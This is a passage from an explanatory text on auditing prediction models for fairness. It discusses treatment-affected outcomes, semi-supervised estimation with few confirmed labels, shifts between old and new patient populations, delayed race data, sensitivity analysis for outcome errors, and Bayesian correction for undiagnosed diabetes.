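Correcting a model for unfairness on recorded outcomes (Y) can make it unfair on the outcomes that matter, which are those that would occur without treatment (Y⁰). In simulated data, Coston and colleagues started with scores whose errors on Y⁰ were equal across two groups, then applied a standard method to equalise the errors on Y. Among people who would have had the event without treatment, scores had fallen short of 1 by an average of 0.50 in both groups. After the correction, the average shortfall was 0.58 in the group that received more treatment and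 0.64 in the other, so the correction did more harm to the group already getting less help. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) describes a method that equalises error rates on Y⁰ instead.

Statins raise the same difficulty, since a correct warning looks like a false alarm when the drug prevents the heart attack. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) therefore assesses heart-risk models against the risk people would have had if nobody had started a statin for ten years. For simplicity, its analysis drops people who left the study or had a competing event first, which can bring back the errors described earlier.

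Wisconsin lacks the records needed for such an audit. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no firm rules for acting on the scores and did not systematically record how schools responded. The state did record which pupils were labelled high-risk, so an auditor could treat the label as the intervention. But the method requires every pupil to have had some chance of not receiving the label, and pupils who scored far enough below the cut-off always received it. Similar pupils with and without the label exist only near the cut-off, where Perdomo and colleagues found fewer than 2,000 among 215,000.

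## Auditing with few confirmed outcomes or late group data

A state can look up whether a pupil graduated, but an expert may have to read a hospital's notes to establish whether a patient had depression. Reading one discharge summary can take ten minutes, and several clinicians often have to agree on the diagnosis. Hospitals therefore tend to have confirmed diagnoses for a few hundred patients and unconfirmed records for many thousands.

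In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2026) developed Infairness, a method that uses records both with and without confirmed outcomes. They tested it on a model that identifies depression from the discharge summaries of critical care patients in Boston. Experts had determined whether 872 patients had depression, and another 28,766 patients had no confirmed diagnosis. The audit compared White patients with all other patients.

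### Estimating the missing diagnoses

The usual approach is to calculate each group's error rates from the 872 confirmed patients and ignore the rest. Infairness is semi-supervised, which means that it learns from labelled cases (those with a confirmed outcome) and unlabelled ones together. It works in three steps:

1. Within each group, fit a model of the confirmed diagnosis Y to the labelled patients. Its inputs are the depression model's score R, its flag D and, if useful, other facts such as age, sex, marital status and insurance.
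2. Use the fitted model to give every unlabelled patient a probability m of having depression.
3. Calculate the fairness measures from the unlabelled patients, with m in place of the unknown Y.

The true positive rate in group a, for example, becomes

TPR(a) = Σ D × m / Σ m

where both sums run over the unlabelled patients in that group.

These probabilities will be wrong for many individuals, so the method needs a way to stop the errors from distorting the group's rate. Some statistical methods correct the estimate afterwards, but here the correction is part of the first step. Because the inputs include a constant and the flag, the fitted model must satisfy two equations among the labelled patients in each group, apart from a small adjustment that stabilises the fit:

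Σ (Y − m) = 0 and Σ D × (Y − m) = 0

The first equation makes the expected number of depressed patients match the confirmed number. The second does the same among flagged patients. Including the score adds a similar equation for measures that use the score. If the labelled patients are a random sample, the errors also nearly cancel among the unlabelled patients, even when the model has the wrong functional form.

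Suppose the depression model flags 30% of a group's 10,000 unlabelled patients and, by chance, 35% of its 200 labelled patients. Experts find depression in 35 of the 70 flagged labelled patients and 13 of the 130 others. The true positive rate among the labelled patients is therefore 35/48, or 72.9%. The simplest version of Infairness assigns each flagged patient a 50% probability of depression and everyone else 10%. Among the 10,000 unlabelled patients, this gives 1,500 expected cases with a flag and 700 without, so the estimated true positive rate is 1,500/2,200, or 68.2%. Using the large sample removes the error from labelling too many flagged patients by chance, but some uncertainty remains because the 50% and 10% still come from only 200 people.

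### What the simulations and the depression audit found

Gao and Gronsbell first tested the method on simulated data with 400 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled people, repeating each test 10,000 times. They compared it with several others, including an earlier semi-supervised method that assumes true risk follows a particular curve as the score rises. When that assumption was wrong, the earlier method underestimated the gap in true positive rates, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time. With 1,000 labelled people, the intervals contained the true gap less than 40% of the time, because the extra labels narrowed them around the wrong value.

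Infairness's estimates were close to the true values, and its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. In two of four more complicated scenarios, adding characteristics that the audited model had not used made Infairness 16% to 37% more efficient for some measures. In the other two, the gain was about 10%. With only 100 labelled people, about 40 of them in the smaller group, the intervals from Infairness and the other methods became less reliable.

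In the depression audit, Infairness reduced the variance of the estimated gaps in true and false positive rates by at least 43.5%, compared with using the labelled patients alone. With Infairness, the 872 confirmed diagnoses therefore gave estimates about as precise as 1,540 would have given without it. Across this audit and another of a chest X-ray model, the reduction was about 50%. The first version of the paper, from 2025, reported a reduction of up to 64%. A 43.5% reduction in variance makes confidence intervals about 25% narrower, and a 64% reduction makes them 40% narrower.

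None of the methods found a statistically significant difference between White and non-White patients. This is weak evidence that the model is fair, since only 27% of patients were non-White and, of those, only the ones with depression count towards the true positive rate.

### Labels from an earlier decade

An auditor of a ten-year heart risk model is in a similar position, with known outcomes for some people and records for many more. But Infairness assumes that the labelled people are a random sample of everyone in the audit. A hospital can meet this assumption for depression by choosing at random which discharge summaries experts read. For heart risk, the people with known ten-year outcomes were scored in 2016 or earlier, and the hospital can't yet find out which of a random sample of its 2026 patients will have a heart attack by 2036. Random sampling doesn't solve the problem for loans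 either, because an expert can't find out whether a rejected borrower would have repaid.

Suppose half of the flagged patients from 2016 had a heart attack within ten years, in both group A and group B. Since then, treatment has improved for group A, and only 40% of its flagged patients from 2026 will have one, while the rate in group B will still be 50%. If the mix of patients has not changed, Infairness would estimate a positive predictive value of 50% for both groups and miss the ten-point gap. Adding more 2026 records would make the estimate look more precise without correcting the error.

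Auditors can correct for some differences between the old and new patients. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate how well a model will perform in a new population when outcomes are known only for some people in the old one. Let X be a person's recorded characteristics and π(X) the chance that someone with those characteristics in the old population has a known outcome. Each person with a known outcome then gets the weight

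(share of the new population with X / share of the old population with X) × 1/π(X)

Suppose people over 65 made up 20% of the 2016 patients and make up 30% of the 2026 patients, and outcomes are known for half of the over-65s from 2016. Each over-65 patient with a known outcome then counts 1.5 × 2 = 3 times. Ulichney and Coston combine such weights with a model of the prediction errors, much like the doubly robust estimate for school dropout warnings.

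They tested this on intensive care records from American hospitals. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its average error at three others whose patients differed in age, race or ethnicity. When they simulated the outcomes so that they knew the true error, their method had the least bias at all three. Correcting only for the mix of patients or only for missing outcomes could give seriously misleading estimates. In a further test with real laboratory results, ignoring the change in patients gave significantly lower error estimates than their method in some cases.

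Like any audit that uses past patients, this one relies on the assumption that past and current patients with the same characteristics have the same risk. In other simulations, Ulichney and Coston gradually broke this assumption, and every method they tried became increasingly biased. Better treatment for group A would break it in the same way. By the end of 2027, an auditor could look for such a change by comparing first-year heart attacks among the 2026 patients with those among the 2016 patients. A difference would be a warning that risk had changed, though risk could still differ in years two to ten even if the first-year results matched.

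### When race arrives late

Every group fairness measure also requires knowing who belongs to which group. Until the records contain patients' race, an auditor cannot check even demographic parity, which can otherwise be checked on a system's first day.

*Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) examines such delays in the records of more than 1,000 American primary care practices across all 50 states. The registry that collected these records dated each change and kept the earlier version, so the researchers could reconstruct what an auditor would have seen at any earlier time. They studied 5.3 million adults whose race was eventually recorded in the registry, and excluded about 900,000 patients whose race was never recorded or could not be classified.

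Race data arrived late for 73% of the adults, and at least 60 days late for more than half of them. Part of the delay fell between a practice recording a patient's race and the registry receiving it. Patients whose race data arrived late were older on average, visited doctors more often and had more health problems, so an auditor who left them out would tend to make every racial group look healthier than it was.

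To measure the effect, the researchers took 1.8 million patients from the first quarter of 2018 and kept their health data for that quarter fixed. Only 59% had a recorded race when the quarter ended. The researchers calculated how common three diagnoses and three kinds of test were in each racial group, then repeated the calculation as more patients' race became known. The table gives the average errors in the first calculation, in percentage points. The last column concerns estimating race from names and addresses:

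| Diagnosis or test | Error in a group's rate | Error in the gap between two groups | Did estimating race significantly improve the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.81 | 0.57 | Yes |
| High blood pressure | 1.49 | 1.05 | No |
| Depression | 0.93 | 0.64 | No |
| Depression screening | 1.02 | 0.86 | No |
| Electrocardiogram | 3.86 | 2.06 | Yes |
| Long-term blood sugar test | 4.78 | 1.34 | Yes |

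The gaps between groups were more accurate than the rates because most errors were in the same direction. For the blood sugar test, the first calculation was about five points too low for Black, Hispanic and White patients, so the gaps between them were nearly right.

Errors were often larger in smaller areas. In Arkansas, the first calculation showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but after three years the difference for the same quarter was more than five percentage points. Doctors would act on the results in individual practices, where 13.4% of the estimated rates for racial groups were wrong by more than ten percentage points. Most errors there were close to zero, and some of the large ones probably arose because a single practice may have few patients of a given race.

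An obvious remedy is to estimate race until the real information arrives. Gosciak and colleagues used a version of the surname-and-address method from the loan audit that also takes account of first names. As in that audit, each patient counts towards a group in proportion to their probability p of belonging to it, so the group's rate becomes

Σ p × Y / Σ p

This made the groups' rates more accurate on average for all six outcomes, but significantly improved the gaps for only three. It tended to overestimate the rates of several minority groups, but never those of White patients. Suppose the first calculation is five points too low for both Black and White patients, and the estimated version is one point too high for Black patients and one point too low for White patients. Both rates are now closer to the truth, but the gap, which was correct before, is off by two points.

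The study compared rates of diagnosis and testing, and did not audit a prediction model. For a ten-year outcome, late race data would mainly affect early checks such as demographic parity, since 99.85% of the patients had their race recorded within three years. But a patient who leaves the practice before anyone records their race may be missing from the final audit too.

Missing group data may matter less when an auditor is choosing a remedy. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) used American census survey data and hid people's race and sex from several methods for making models fairer. This changed which method the audit recommended in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete group data but a different random sample changed the recommendation in 53.8%. Tomar kept the group data complete for measuring gaps between groups,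 so the result does not show that an auditor could measure those gaps accurately without it.

### How many errors would overturn a finding?

Complete records can still contain wrong outcomes, which can make the measured gap between groups shrink while the true gap grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) gives an example from models that outline parts of images. When the level of deliberate errors in the outlines for a set of face photographs rose from 50% to 75%, the gap appeared to fall from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points. Measured against the correct outlines, the gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

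If auditors don't know how many outcomes are wrong, they can calculate how many errors it would take to change their conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. Suppose that 9,000 people belong to group A and 1,000 to group B, and 20% of each group has a recorded event. The model flagged 1,260 of the 1,800 people with events in A (70%) and 120 of the 200 in B (60%). If the records sometimes miss events but never invent them, the gap disappears if they missed 67 events among flagged people in B:

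(120 + 67)/(200 + 67) = 70%

That is 0.67% of everyone in the audit. If the records can also contain false events, 29 false events are enough if they all belong to unflagged people in B, since 120/171 is also 70%. The auditor then has to judge whether this many errors of this kind are plausible.

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, turned such calculations into a general method, which reproduces the earlier limits for unrecorded reoffending in the COMPAS data. An auditor states which errors are possible and sets a maximum share δ of wrong outcomes. If Y is the true outcome and Y′ the recorded one, a computer then searches for the smallest and largest gaps that fit the records and satisfy

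P(Y′ ≠ Y) ≤ δ

The method can also account for people missing from the data and for decisions that affect the outcome, such as the interest rate on a loan.

Fawkes and colleagues applied this method to 14 datasets often used in fairness research. Demographic parity was the least sensitive to errors, and equal predictive values were the most sensitive. In a widely used income dataset, they tested a model trained to have equal true and false positive rates across groups. When they allowed for up to 5% of outcomes being wrong and 5% of people being missing, the gap in these rates could be as large as is possible for any model.

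That is a worst case, in which nearly all the errors can fall in the group and category where they affect the result most, so even a few can matter a lot in a small group. To narrow the range, the auditor needs information about the errors from outside the data, such as how common they are or whether records ever include events that didn't happen.

The range can also be too narrow if an auditor makes an assumption for convenience, such as that records miss events equally often among flagged and unflagged people. That assumption would leave the true positive rate unchanged, as with missed cancers, but it could be false because doctors may look harder for disease in people whom a model has flagged. Fawkes and colleagues therefore recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, so that auditors can see which assumptions produce the result.

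### Estimating undiagnosed disease

An auditor who has evidence about errors in the recorded outcomes can use it to estimate the true ones. A Bayesian measurement model treats the true outcome as unknown and describes how it leads to the recorded one. The auditor enters existing knowledge as a prior, a range of plausible values with a probability for each, so the results reflect uncertainty about the records.

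Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, used this approach to predict diabetes from data on diagnoses. Earlier research had estimated that 29% of Americans with diabetes but no health insurance were undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. If 10% of each group has a diagnosis, the true rates are therefore

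Insured: 10%/0.84 = 11.9%

Uninsured: 10%/0.71 = 14.1%

The equal diagnosis rates hide a gap of about two percentage points.

The model gives each person an unseen level of severity, u, which depends on characteristics such as age. A person has diabetes if u is at least 0, but doctors diagnose it only if u exceeds a higher threshold. Mikhaeil and colleagues set this threshold at about 0.21 for insured people and 0.38 for uninsured people to reproduce the 16% and 29%. They also added a small random amount to account for differences in how readily people see a doctor, and assumed that nobody was falsely diagnosed.

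The national health survey that supplied the data also measured blood sugar, which made it possible to check the results. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes, and including insurance status made the problem worse for uninsured people. The measurement model's predictions closely matched those of a model trained on true disease status, for both insured and uninsured people. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 85.8% to 86.2%, so a developer who looked at nothing else might have seen little reason to use the measurement model.

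More diagnosis data would not have revealed the right thresholds, because diagnoses alone cannot show how much diabetes doctors miss. In a separate simulation of crime and arrests, wrong assumptions about how neighbourhood relates to behaviour brought back the systematic errors the model was supposed to remove. When the evidence for such assumptions is weak, Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend trying a range of values, a form of sensitivity analysis.

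For diabetes, the outside evidence covered 2011 to 2020 and the survey data 2011 to 2018, so both described roughly the same period. An audit of ten-year heart risk would require knowing how many heart attacks the records miss in each group over the same ten years. Experts could find some of these by reviewing a random sample of patient files from each group, but only if the heart attacks had left some evidence in the files. They would miss heart attacks in patients who had moved away or never saw a doctor.
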